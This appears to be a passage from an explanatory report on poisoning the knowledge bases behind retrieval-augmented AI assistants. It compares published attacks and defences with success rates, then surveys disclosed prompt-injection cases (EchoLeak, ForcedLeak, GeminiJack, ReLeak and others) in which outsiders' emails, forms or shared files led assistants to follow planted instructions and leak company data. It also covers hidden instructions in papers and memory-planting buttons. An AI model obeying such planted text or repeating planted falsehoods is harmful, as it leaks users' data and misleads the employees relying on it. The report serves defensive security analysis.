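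Yu and colleagues tested this on 50 questions from each of five datasets, covering science (SciFact), finance (FiQA) and general knowledge (the other three). They compared it with ordinary retrieval and four other defences. One of these, TrustRAG, is unrelated to the system of the same name by Liu and colleagues. The table shows how often the answer endorsed the attacker's false claim.

| System | SciFact | FiQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA | Average |
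|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 62.0% | 18.0% | 8.2% | 20.9% | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| Paraphrasing | 58.0% | 26.0% | 10.2% | 16.3% | 30.6% | 28.2% |
| TrustRAG (scores documents by agreement) | 60.0% | 14.0% | 8.2% | 23.3% | 24.5% | 26.0% |
| Debate between models | 38.0% | 12.0% | 6.1% | 11.6% | 16.3% | 16.8% |
| RobustRAG (answers from separate groups of passages) | 44.0% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 9.3% | 6.1% | 14.3% |
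| Cordon-MAS | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

Telling a single model to look for contradictions was much less effective than separating the work. On SciFact and Natural Questions, the instruction reduced the attacker's success only from 34% to 24%. Sometimes the model's reasoning identified a contradiction, but its answer still repeated the false claim.

Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of the questions when there was no attack. It did worst on HotpotQA, where an answer often requires facts from several documents and the extractor handles each document separately. Overall, it answered about 49% of the questions correctly, compared with 53% for ordinary retrieval. Ordinary retrieval got the other 47% wrong, while Cordon-MAS got about 11% wrong and declined to answer the rest. It also cost 2.8 times as much to run.

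The 2.1% average is less reliable than it looks. On SciFact, the attacker's success rate was 2.0% on one random sample of questions and 26.5% on another. The defence is also weaker against several false documents that support one another, whose claims passed the audit 70.3% of the time. In a different attack on SciFact, five documents that presented the false claim as a recent correction succeeded 26% of the time.

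For company facts, relying on agreement has the same weakness here as in RA-RAG's voting. If only the approved policy states the current refund period, the auditor might reject the true claim for lack of support, while anyone who can send several tickets could supply support for a false one. Yu and colleagues suggest adding information about where each claim came from, which would let the auditor accept the board's policy on its own authority. They instead tested a check against the model's general knowledge. That can help with a false scientific claim, but the model's general knowledge doesn't include how long one camping chain gives customers to return a tent.

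## The view that poisoned documents can be caught before the answer

The clerk who asks about refunds needs a correct answer and has little reason to care who wrote the passages behind it. Many researchers therefore work on the steps between the index and the answer. They accept that bad documents will sometimes get into a knowledge base, and try to keep those documents out of the prompt or at least stop them from changing the answer. If this worked reliably, the camping chain could leave its ticket form open and index everything, without approving documents or labelling sources.

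The case for this view starts with how much can go wrong for an attacker. Getting a document into the index isn't enough. The search also has to choose it over genuine passages, and the model then has to follow it rather than the other text in the prompt. The success rates in the experiments therefore combine two chances:

P(success | text gets in) = P(search selects it) × P(answer follows it | search selects it)

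If the search selects a false ticket half the time, and the model bases its answer on it in 40% of those cases, the attack works 20% of the time. Halving both figures cuts that to 5%, so modest improvements to the search and the model could together make a large difference, without anyone needing to know who wrote the ticket.

### From five planted documents to one

Most later work builds on *PoisonedRAG* (2024), in which an attacker planted just five texts for each target question in a database of millions, and the system gave the attacker's answer 90% of the time. Many of these experiments put only five passages in the prompt, so the planted texts can take up all five places.

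Someone who can add text only once can't do that. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore limited the attacker to one text per question. Its attack, CorruptRAG, presents the false answer as newer information. Two papers from 2026 keep the same limit.

*ToxicRAG* also disguises the false answer as an update. It succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions, depending on the question set and which of four small open models wrote the answer. PoisonedRAG's method succeeded on 22% to 46% when limited to one document.

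The highest of those figures come from a tiny index. For Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, the researchers indexed at most 127 of the collection's roughly 2.7 million genuine passages, alongside 100 planted ones. Planted passages therefore made up at least 44% of the index, and the search could hardly avoid retrieving them.

In a test on another dataset, MS MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages, the search returned a planted document for only 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%. The models therefore seem to have followed the false document more than 90% of the time when they received it. These results suggest that a company using a small model would have to rely almost entirely on the search to keep planted documents out.

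### What chunking and reranking change

A company's search is usually more elaborate than the one in these experiments. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier attacks against a system that cuts documents into chunks and reranks the search results. With GPT-4o answering questions from the Natural Questions dataset, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88% to 13%. Two newer attacks fell from 90% to 15% and from 94% to 32%.

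Nie and colleagues attribute this mainly to a mismatch of scale. The attackers had designed whole documents to resemble the question, but the search compares the question with chunks. When the researchers cut PoisonedRAG's documents into the smallest chunks, the best chunk typically kept about 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question, but a chunk needed about 70% to get through the reranker reliably. Rerankers also favour passages that answer the question clearly on their own, and fragments often don't.

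The protection didn't hold against an attack that Nie and colleagues designed for chunked and reranked text. The attack succeeded 92% of the time in the same GPT-4o test. Their attacker had no access to the target system but had open models similar to those in the target system. A customer with a grudge is unlikely to go to that trouble, though a competent criminal might.

The experiments also used chunks of 128 to 512 characters, much smaller than the roughly 2,000 that Microsoft suggests. A planted document of 100 words has roughly 600 characters, so it would fit whole in one chunk of the size Microsoft suggests, though the reranker could still reject it.

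### Combining keyword and vector search

Many companies already combine vector search with keyword search because it gives better results. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested whether this also stops planted documents. The system added two scores for each document *d* and question *q*:

score(*q*, *d*) = *α* · *v*(*q*, *d*) + (1 − *α*) · *b*(*q*, *d*)

Here *v* measures similarity of meaning, *b* measures shared keywords, and *α* is the weight on meaning. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

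Each attack planted two documents that had to appear together in the top five results. In a collection of 67,941 questions and answers about computer security, 19 of 50 attacks (38%) achieved this with vector search alone, and none did once keywords made up 30% of the score. The attacker had tuned the documents' vectors but not their vocabulary, so the keyword score lowered their rank.

Thornton then tuned documents for both scores, and the search returned both documents in all 25 trials. The paper gives this attack a success rate of 20% to 44% because it counts only attacks whose documents also stayed out of the results for most ordinary questions. The relevant figure is 25 out of 25 for an attacker who wants a single wrong refund and doesn't need to avoid notice for months. These trials used a sample of 2,000 documents, which gave the planted ones less competition.

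The attacker also needs to know something about the target. In a small test on 156,777 documents from a network security company, poisoned documents tuned for other collections never appeared in the results, while those tuned with the company's own embedding model ranked first or second in all three scenarios.

Combining the two scores works best against text that a program has tuned to look relevant. A false ticket in plain English may need no tuning. For example, a ticket with the false claim that customers have 300 days to return a tent for a refund already shares its subject and vocabulary with the clerk's question.

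### Removing passages that are too alike

Other defences examine the passages after the search has chosen them. One clue is that several planted documents pushing the same false answer tend to resemble one another. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, use this clue and then ask the model for its own view. This is the TrustRAG that performed poorly beside Cordon-MAS. It works in three steps:

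1. The software groups the retrieved passages by the similarity of their vectors and removes those that look suspiciously alike.
2. The model answers the question from its general knowledge, without the passages.
3. The model compares that answer with the remaining passages, resolves any conflicts and decides what to rely on.

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the model's own assessment helped most when only one passage in five was false, because a single false passage has no others to resemble.

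Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, develop the grouping idea without asking the model for its view:

1. The search returns ten passages instead of five.
2. The software deletes near-copies, keeping the highest-ranked version of each.
3. It groups the remaining passages by meaning, adjusting how close they must be according to how spread out the results are for that question.
4. It gives every group of three or more passages a suspicion score and removes the group with the highest score.
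5. The model answers from what is left.

Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the suspicion score is

*S* = *r* × log(*n* + 1) / *σ*

where *r* is the group's similarity to the question, *n* is the number of passages and *σ* is their average distance from the group's centre. Large, tight groups that closely match the question score highest. If two groups are alike except that one is twice as tight, its score is twice as high.

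In 896 of 900 test cases, the planted passages were closer to one another than to the genuine ones. With GPT-4o and five planted passages, GuardRAG reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 8% on HotpotQA, from 40% to 0% on Natural Questions and from 23% to 2% on MS MARCO. An attacker who knew how GuardRAG worked and chose passages to get around it still succeeded 23% of the time on HotpotQA with Llama-2-13B, an older open model, compared with 77% without the defence.

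GuardRAG doesn't remove groups of one or two passages, so a single false ticket gets through. It can also remove legitimate passages. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a system that nobody had attacked, GuardRAG discarded 36% of the legitimate text, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%.

That combination could lead GuardRAG to remove the camping chain's correct pages. Suppose five staff pages explain the 30-day refund period in slightly different words, and one customer's ticket mentions 300 days. The five pages form a large, tight group that closely matches the question, so GuardRAG may remove all of them. If the ticket is worded differently enough to fall outside the group, it would then be the only passage left that gives a refund period.

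### Answering separately and taking a vote

RobustRAG, described in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), limits how much any passage can affect the answer. It divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer the question once from each group, and then combines the answers, for example by counting the keywords they share. A planted passage can affect only its own group's answer, so a few planted passages leave most of the answers unchanged. Under certain conditions, the researchers can prove that the final answer will withstand a given number of planted passages.

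*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) points out that RobustRAG's proof assumes clean passages outnumber malicious ones in the retrieved text. *TriShieldRAG* reports the same limit for its own checks during retrieval and generation, which recover the right answer only when planted passages are a minority.

Inside a company, the system's answer may be wrong even when most of the retrieved passages are genuine. Suppose the clerk asks about the refund period and the search returns five passages, two of which an outsider submitted through the ticket form. The system then answers from each passage separately.

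| Passage | Answer from this passage alone |
|---|---|
| Refund policy | 30 days |
| Ticket from an outsider | 300 days |
| Another ticket from the same outsider | 300 days |
| Guide to cleaning a tent | No answer |
| Notice about opening hours | No answer |

Honest passages outnumber planted ones by three to two, but 300 days wins the vote by two to one, because the guide and the notice contain nothing about refunds. In a simple vote, the correct answer wins only if

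*h* > *c*

where *h* is the number of groups that give the correct answer and *c* is the number that give the attacker's. To win, the attacker needs *h* + 1 groups. If four news sites report the date of an election, that means five planted passages. If only one company document gives the refund period, it means two tickets.

One ticket is enough to tie the vote. The system could then decline to answer, but the clerk would have to look up the policy, and anyone who could send a ticket could stop the assistant from helping with refunds.

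Separating the passages also makes it harder to combine facts. In the example of the tent returned after 36 days, the clerk needed the refund policy, the wiki page about late couriers and the customer's email. If each is in a different group, no group contains enough information to show that a refund may be due.

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme version of this in its own simplified copy of RobustRAG, using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On HotpotQA, where answers often require several documents, attacks succeeded 1% of the time, but the system answered only 5% of questions correctly. The paper attributes this to an unusually strict setting rather than to the method itself.

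### Checking the numbers

Both grouping and vector search have trouble with a document that is genuine except for one figure. According to *RAGShield* (2026), a passage still had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to the original after a tax deduction in it was changed by $50,000, because embeddings mainly capture the topic. A refund policy that gives 300 days would look almost identical to one that gives 30.

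RAGShield checks the figures directly. It extracts dollar amounts and percentages from government documents and identifies what each one refers to, such as a particular deduction. It then compares each figure with a register of values compiled from the whole collection, and flags changes that fall outside the government's usual update dates. In a test based on real US tax documents, it detected all 430 altered figures, while methods based on embeddings missed 79% to 90% of them.

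This is the most promising of these defences for the refund policy, as long as someone extends it to periods of time. If the register already contains 30 days, then 300 days stands out, whether it appears in the policy or in a ticket. The software still couldn't determine whether the board had changed the rule, since a shop has no fixed date for doing so. A manager would have to decide, which brings back part of the approval process.

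Where the check takes place also matters. Yingyan He's check of the numbers in a knowledge graph barely changed the attack's success rate. Comparing numbers also won't catch a false sentence that contains no numbers, such as one that says sale items are refundable.

### How much a better model helps

*DenialRAG* tested whether stronger models disregard false documents, using eight models, five kinds of planted text, and only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. In the paper's own attack, the planted text mentions the correct answer and rejects it. The table shows some of the results, averaged over Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. Each attack used one document.

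| Model | DenialRAG | CorruptRAG | Instruction-style text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 77% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 46% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 84% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40% | 79% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 52% | 52% | 37% |

Newer models weren't consistently safer. GPT-5.2 gave the attacker's answer more often than the older GPT-4o under all five attacks and on all three question sets. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.2, but CorruptRAG still succeeded against it on 69% to 91% of questions, depending on the set.

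Leading models resist hidden commands much better when the attacker wants an agent to take an action. In tests of CaMeL, planted instructions almost never worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.5, even without protection. CorruptRAG instead supplies a false fact that looks like a recent update. Users want the model to rely on recent updates, and companies connect models to their documents for that purpose. Developers can train a model to ignore commands in documents, but training it to ignore new facts would make it useless for questions about current policy.

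Defences can make up for some of this. The next table gives the same study's average success rates when the system used one of five published defences.

| Defence | DenialRAG on GPT-5.2 | CorruptRAG on GPT-5.2 | DenialRAG on GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 84% | 74% |
| Rewording the question before the search | 60% | 82% | 61% |
| TrustRAG | 41% | 72% | 41% |
| InstructRAG (tells the model to be sceptical) | 22% | 24% | 20% |
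| RobustRAG | 20% | 22% | 14% |
| AstuteRAG (compares passages with the model's own knowledge) | 8% | 6% | 64% |

AstuteRAG was the best defence for GPT-5.2 but did little for the smaller GPT-5-mini. It relies on the model's own knowledge to identify false answers, and GPT-5.2's knowledge was often sufficient for questions about films, places and famous people. That knowledge wouldn't help with the camping chain's refund period, so the 8% probably wouldn't carry over to questions about company policy. The part of TrustRAG that uses the model's own answer has the same limitation.

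Thornton's comparison of models covered a different kind of harm. The planted documents contained dangerous advice, such as how to switch off login checks during an emergency. Each model faced 15 scenarios in which the documents had already reached the prompt. Judged by an automatic comparison with the planted text, the attack succeeded 7 times with GPT-5.3, 8 times each with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, 9 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 times with Llama 4. With only 15 scenarios, the differences among the first four mean little.

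Another model then judged how unsafe the replies were, and found a safety problem in one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, five of GPT-5.3's and 13 of GPT-4o's. Claude had done slightly worse than GPT-4o on the earlier measure, but it had often referred to the planted advice without giving usable instructions.

### What counts as a successful attack

Many studies, including *DenialRAG*, count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the reply, so a warning such as "one ticket says 300 days, but the policy says 30" would count as a success. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested the small model Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA questions with one planted passage. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies, but a second model, acting as judge, found that only 35 of the 100 clearly endorsed it, and was unsure about nine. Some of the high figures for GPT-5.5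 might also be lower if only clear endorsements counted.

Counting only the attacks that a defence prevents causes a different problem, because the defence can also introduce errors. Dahal and Xiong compared answers to the same questions with and without each defence:

net reduction = attacks prevented − attacks introduced

Their adapted version of TrustRAG prevented 20 successful attacks on HotpotQA but introduced 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. When the researchers read those 40 pairs of answers, they confirmed 16 of the prevented attacks but only 6 of the new ones. In the other 14 new cases, the reply produced with TrustRAG mentioned the false answer but questioned or rejected the evidence for it. The usual way of counting included these replies as successful attacks, which hid the benefit of TrustRAG.

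It is less clear whether the defended answers were useful. For 147 of 200 ordinary HotpotQA questions, the judge couldn't decide whether TrustRAG's answer was correct. A clerk who received a vague answer might be safe from the attacker but would still have to check the policy.

Simply telling Llama-3-8B to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the share of replies that endorsed the false answer from 35% to 61%. InstructRAG's sceptical instructions worked much better on GPT-5.2, so a company can't assume that a warning tested on one model will help another.

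Dahal and Xiong also tested filters that look for unusual patterns in the search scores, such as a large gap between one passage and the rest. On HotpotQA, two of these filters caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage. When the attacker planted five passages per question, the same filters caught none of 96, because false passages dominated the results and none stood out. GuardRAG has the opposite weakness, since it needs at least three similar passages before it removes anything. A company could run both kinds of filter, but two planted passages might still evade both. The attacker seldom needs more than one passage to work, since in 91 of 92 successful five-passage attacks on Natural Questions, at least one was enough by itself.

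Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, question whether published tests of filters measure the right thing. PoisonedRAG's software puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted passage. Real documents rarely begin that way, so a filter can do well by detecting the copied question rather than false content. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, at least eight used planted text of this kind, and another five used text with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition.

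Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question from PoisonedRAG's passages. The search still returned 93% of them, but RAGuard, a filter that scores a passage's wording and its similarity to the question, missed 76% of them, up from 19%. In a separate test on medical documents, making the planted text as long as the genuine text was enough to raise the share missed by TrustRAG's grouping step from zero to 83%.

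The paper's title refers to the difference between ranking passages by suspicion and deciding which ones to block. One measure of ranking is the chance that a filter gives a random planted passage a more suspicious score than a random honest one. Kumar and Sahaym's own filter scored 95% on this measure in the medical test. But at the cut-off it used, it missed 99% of the planted passages, because nearly all of their scores fell just on the passing side. A different cut-off would have caught more of them but also blocked more honest text.

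Twelve of the 21 evaluations don't report how much honest text the filter removes at the cut-off it uses. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, TrustRAG's grouping step removed 24% of the honest documents it screened. Such losses matter less in an encyclopedia, because other articles repeat the same facts. If the filter removed the camping chain's documents at the same rate, the refund policy would be missing from about a quarter of the answers that depend on it, and in those answers nothing would contradict a false ticket that got past the filter.

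## Whether outsiders already have write access

Whether a company needs to worry about a false ticket depends on whether a stranger's text can reach an employee's assistant. If it can't, the insider view is largely right, and the company can rely on accounts, logs and the threat of dismissal. Otherwise, those controls cover only some of the people who can write to the knowledge base, since outsiders can't be dismissed.

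Since 2024, security firms have tested whether outsiders can write into the data used by AI products from Slack, Microsoft, Salesforce and Google. In each case below, the researchers planted an instruction rather than a false fact. The assistant or agent read it during normal work and could then be made to leak company data.

### From a chat account to an ordinary email

The first well-known case still required an insider. In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor showed that anyone with an account in a company's Slack workspace could post an instruction in a public channel and influence what Slack AI, the chat program's assistant, told a colleague. If the colleague asked about something stored in a private channel, the answer could trick them into giving that information away. Slack released a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

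EchoLeak, an attack that researchers at Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, didn't require an account. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the attacker only had to send an email, from any address, to someone who used Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about an everyday workplace subject, Copilot searched the mailbox, retrieved the email and followed its instructions, with access to everything else it had retrieved for that employee. Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open or click anything.

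Only employees who signed in could use Copilot, but outsiders could send email that it searched. Microsoft had a filter to keep planted instructions from reaching the model, but the email got past it because it looked like a message to its human recipient. Ravia considers such messages inherently difficult to detect. The researchers knew of no administrator setting or employee precaution that would have prevented the attack.

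Microsoft fixed the flaw and, according to Ravia, confirmed that it had affected no customers.

Eighteen months later, the same team, now part of Cato Networks, followed up with *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which presents three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each attack began with an email the employee never opened, followed by an ordinary work question. Microsoft's defences against planted instructions blocked none of the three. Microsoft rated one of the flaws critical, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10.

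Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between July 29 and August 20, 2026. Microsoft fixed the first on September 17 and the others on November 11 and 15, so the last fix came 12 to 16 weeks after the report. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) adds that Cato knows of no real attacks that used the flaws.

### Public forms

Many companies have a web form for outsiders who want a salesperson to contact them. Salesforce's version, Web-to-Lead, turns each submission into a lead, a record of a possible customer in the company's sales database.

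ForcedLeak, which Noma Security disclosed in September 2025, used this form to reach Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building AI agents. *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* (Apostol, 2025) describes how a stranger's instruction, entered in a free-text field, stayed in the database until an employee asked the agent to process the lead. The agent then followed the stranger's instruction as well as the employee's and could give away customer records. Noma reported the problem to Salesforce on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce introduced a fix on September 8, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*.

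In April 2026, another firm, Capsule Security, published two similar findings. One again involved Agentforce and a public lead form. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), the form accepted any text from people who hadn't signed in, and the agent treated that text as trusted instructions.

The other involved Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Text that someone entered in a SharePoint form could trigger actions that a company had connected to its agent, which could send customer data to an outsider. Microsoft had disclosed this flaw three months earlier, and its entry in MITRE's public catalogue of security flaws, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dates from January 22.

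The camping chain's ticket form is similar to these forms. If people had to sign in, the chain would know more about who they are, but anyone who could open a customer account could still write into the knowledge base.

### Shared documents and invitations

In December 2025, Noma Security disclosed GeminiJack, a vulnerability in Google's Gemini Enterprise. An outsider could plant instructions by sharing a document or by sending a calendar invitation or an email, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*. Expert Insights' *GeminiJack Flaw Shows How A Single Poisoned Workspace File Could Hijack Enterprise* (2025) explains that when an employee later ran a standard search, Gemini retrieved the planted item and carried out its instructions with the employee's permissions.

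Of these channels, the shared document fits the insider view least well. An administrator who checks who can edit the company's own files may miss it, because the outsider owns the document and grants the employee access. Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* reports that the same weakness previously existed in Vertex AI Search, Google's search service for companies that build their own assistants.

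### Support tickets and vendors' content

In June 2025, Cato Networks demonstrated an attack using Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help desk product. An outsider filed a support ticket containing instructions. When a support engineer asked a connected AI assistant to deal with the ticket, the assistant followed those instructions with the engineer's access.

No comparable public case appears to have begun with a vendor's manual or help page. Vendors also have less reason to attack because they would risk losing a contract. But a vendor, or someone who had taken over its account, could use the GeminiJack route just by sharing a document.

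### The cases side by side

| Case | Writer | Where the text landed | Employee's request | What the fix changed | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, August 2024 | Anyone with a workspace account | Public chat channel | A question about private information | Not public | Slack had no evidence of any |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Anyone who could email the employee | Mailbox | A workplace question | Not described by the finders | None, according to Microsoft |
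| Jira demonstration, June 2025 | Anyone who could file a ticket | Help desk | Deal with the ticket | Unclear | None reported |
| ForcedLeak, September 2025 | Anyone who found the form | Sales database | Process a new lead | Where data could go | None reported |
| GeminiJack, December 2025 | Anyone who could email, invite or share a document with an employee | Mail, calendar or shared documents | A standard search | How the assistant used its index | None reported |
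| Copilot Studio form, April 2026 | Anyone who could fill in the form | SharePoint | Unclear | Not public | None known to Microsoft |
| Agentforce form, April 2026 | Anyone who found the form | Sales database | Work on leads | Unclear | None reported |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Anyone who could email the employee | Mailbox | A work question | Where data could go | None known to Cato |

Only the Slack attack, as tested, required an account at the target company. In the others, outsiders effectively already had write access, because a stranger's text reached the prompt and changed what the assistant did. The insider view therefore covers only part of the problem for any company that connects an assistant to its mail, public forms or documents shared from outside.

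The assistant acts with an employee's permissions, so limiting what employees can read still limits the damage. That is a good reason to fix oversharing. But it doesn't keep the stranger's text out, and a support clerk needs access to customers' records to do the job.

### What the fixes changed

No vendor is known to have responded by stopping outsiders from writing to the knowledge base. That would mean rejecting mail from strangers or closing the forms companies use to hear from them.

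Salesforce's fix for ForcedLeak restricts Agentforce to trusted web addresses, which makes it harder for an agent to pass information to an outsider. Microsoft's three ReLeak fixes also seem to have been aimed at stopping data from leaving, since Faisal describes three ways it could leave and one fix for each. Microsoft made the fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

The vendor can make this change for every customer at once, and honest senders don't notice it. It also works even if the model remains easy to fool, because an assistant that follows a stranger's instruction to send data can't do much harm if the data can't get out.

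However, preventing leaks requires closing every route by which data can leave, and new features can add more. When Capsule tested Agentforce after the ForcedLeak fix, instructions in a public lead form could still get data out by another route. Between EchoLeak and ReLeak, an email from a stranger remained a way into Copilot, while new abilities such as creating files and running code gave data new ways out. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made".

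Blocking the ways data can leave the system also doesn't prevent harm from false facts. A ticket with the wrong refund period, like Eve's sales report in ConfusedPilot, causes harm when someone reads the AI's answer.

Noma reported the GeminiJack weakness in June 2025, and Google resolved it by November. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search interact with their retrieval and indexing systems, and separated the two products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. These changes could also help against false facts if they gave less weight to text from outsiders. But SC Media reported that Google hadn't disclosed the technical details, so customers can't tell whether the changes do this.

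Reports on Capsule's Agentforce finding conflict. Security Boulevard reported that Microsoft and Salesforce had both fixed their flaws. Capsule said Salesforce had neither published an advisory nor listed the flaw in the public catalogue. A company that uses Agentforce with a public form would do better to test its own setup than to rely on either account.

This kind of fix also doesn't remove text already in the database, so a later flaw could make an instruction planted before the fix effective again. After ForcedLeak, Information Security Buzz advised companies to search their existing leads for submissions with unusual instructions or formatting.

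### How much the demonstrations prove

Those who found the vulnerabilities have a commercial interest in alarming readers. TechFinitive's *GeminiJack zero-click vulnerability exposes dangerous underbelly of the AI revolution* points out that Noma sells a platform for securing AI agents. Ravia ends by recommending Aim's product, and also claims that EchoLeak caused "the complete compromise of M365 Copilot data integrity". Integrity normally means that data is correct and unaltered, but the demonstration showed data being leaked, not changed.

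The vendors have the opposite interest, but they largely confirmed the findings. Microsoft gave its flaws official identifiers and severity scores, and Salesforce and Google changed their products. Those responses would be hard to explain if outsiders' text had never reached the assistants. The existence of the flaws is therefore well established, even though most of the details come from firms with something to sell.

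It is less clear how well the attacks would work in a busy company. Ravia reports that the test email came up for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate. An email about a single subject would have "a relatively poor retrieval rate", because only questions close to that subject would bring it up. A real mailbox might also contain thousands of genuine messages that match the question better.

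A poor rate for each question may not protect anyone for long, since the email stays in the mailbox. If each question has a chance *r* of retrieving it, and the employee asks *m* questions, then

P(retrieved at least once) = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵐ

An employee who asks 20 questions a day for 20 working days asks 400 in a month. If *r* is 1%, the chance that at least one of them retrieves the email is about 98%. If *r* is 0.1%, the chance is still about 33%. These figures assume that the questions are independent, which overstates the chance of retrieval because people tend to ask about the same few subjects. The model would also have to follow the email's instruction. As the tests of CaMeL showed, the strongest recent models rarely follow planted instructions, although attackers who keep adjusting their text succeed more often.

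The official severity scores don't settle how serious the problem is for answers. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's rating of the Copilot Studio flaw, which lists a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity. That makes sense for a flaw that leaks customer records. But a security team that ranks its work by such scores will see a public form mainly as a leak risk, and may overlook that outsiders could also use it to insert false information.

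### What "no known victims" means

Assurances that nobody was harmed vary in strength. Microsoft can examine its own systems, so its assurance about EchoLeak carries some weight, though Ravia doesn't explain how Microsoft checked. Cato can't look inside other companies' mailboxes, so its statement that it knows of no ReLeak victims mostly means that nobody has told it of one. Faisal attributes the ReLeak assurance to Microsoft in the article's subheading but to Cato in the text, and it would carry more weight coming from Microsoft.

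Microsoft rated the Copilot Studio flaw "Not Exploited". The American cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, according to the copy of its assessment in Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026). CISA's record adds some support, but the agency may have had no separate way to see what happened inside Microsoft's service.

Victims are unlikely to report an attack. An employee who gets a normal-looking answer has no reason to suspect an email they never opened, and EchoLeak could also keep Copilot from citing the email. The lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried an attack.

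Incident databases can lead readers to make the opposite mistake and count demonstrations as attacks, as two OECD entries show. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) is about Capsule's research, but its AI-generated title suggests that criminals stole data. *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) collects assessments of several news articles about one flaw. According to one assessment, Google fixed the flaw before any harm occurred, but according to another, it caused direct harm.

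### Attacks outside research

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a criminal stealing a company's data by planting text for Copilot, Agentforce or Gemini Enterprise. The closest real attack was on a software project.

In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an AI coding assistant, that installed another program on users' computers. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before the developers withdrew it. The developers had been using an AI agent to sort new problem reports in their public issue tracker, where anyone with a free account could post. About a week before the unauthorised release, the security researcher Adnan Khan had shown that text in such a report could, through several further steps, let an attacker steal the credentials needed to publish the software. According to Khan, somebody else found his test and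 used the method against Cline.

An issue tracker is much like a ticket form, so this case shows that at least one attacker has used the channel in a real attack. But the agent ran automatically and had unusually useful access, so we can infer little from it about an assistant that only answers a clerk's questions.

Marketers have been more active, or at least easier to catch. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported finding more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies behind website buttons with labels such as "Summarize with AI". Visitors expected a summary, but the prompt also included an instruction for their assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant complied, the company had written to the assistant's memory without having an account or sending an email. Microsoft's figures count attempts and don't show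 how often assistants complied.

Academics have done something similar. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* found that 17 research papers from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions for AI systems to review them favourably. The academics were betting that some reviewers would use an AI assistant, just as a job applicant might bet that a program will screen their CV.

Both examples involved ordinary people with something to gain, rather than criminals or security firms, though neither involved breaking into a company's knowledge base. For the camping chain, this suggests that a supplier who wants better reviews of its tents, or a customer who wants a late refund, may be more likely to plant text than a thief who wants the customer database.

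### How to find out how common such attacks are

The available forecasts don't help much, because they cover one flaw at a time and don't count planted texts. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. For the Copilot Studio flaw, STAR Labs lists 1.4% and Exploit Intel lists 0.13%, possibly because they copied the score on different dates.

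A company could start by reading a random sample of what outsiders have sent it. If a share *f* of all items contains planted text, and a reviewer recognises a share *c* of the planted items, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is

P(none found) = (1 − *fc*)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for *f* of roughly 3/(*nc*). If the camping chain checks 3,000 tickets and finds no planted instructions, and its reviewers recognise every one they see, it can be fairly confident that no more than one ticket in a thousand contains one. That is up to 25 in 25,000 tickets. If the reviewers recognise only half of them, the limit rises to 50.

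Software could scan every ticket for instructions, but it would miss those written to look like an ordinary message, as the EchoLeak email was. False facts are even harder to detect, because most customers who write the wrong refund period have misremembered it.

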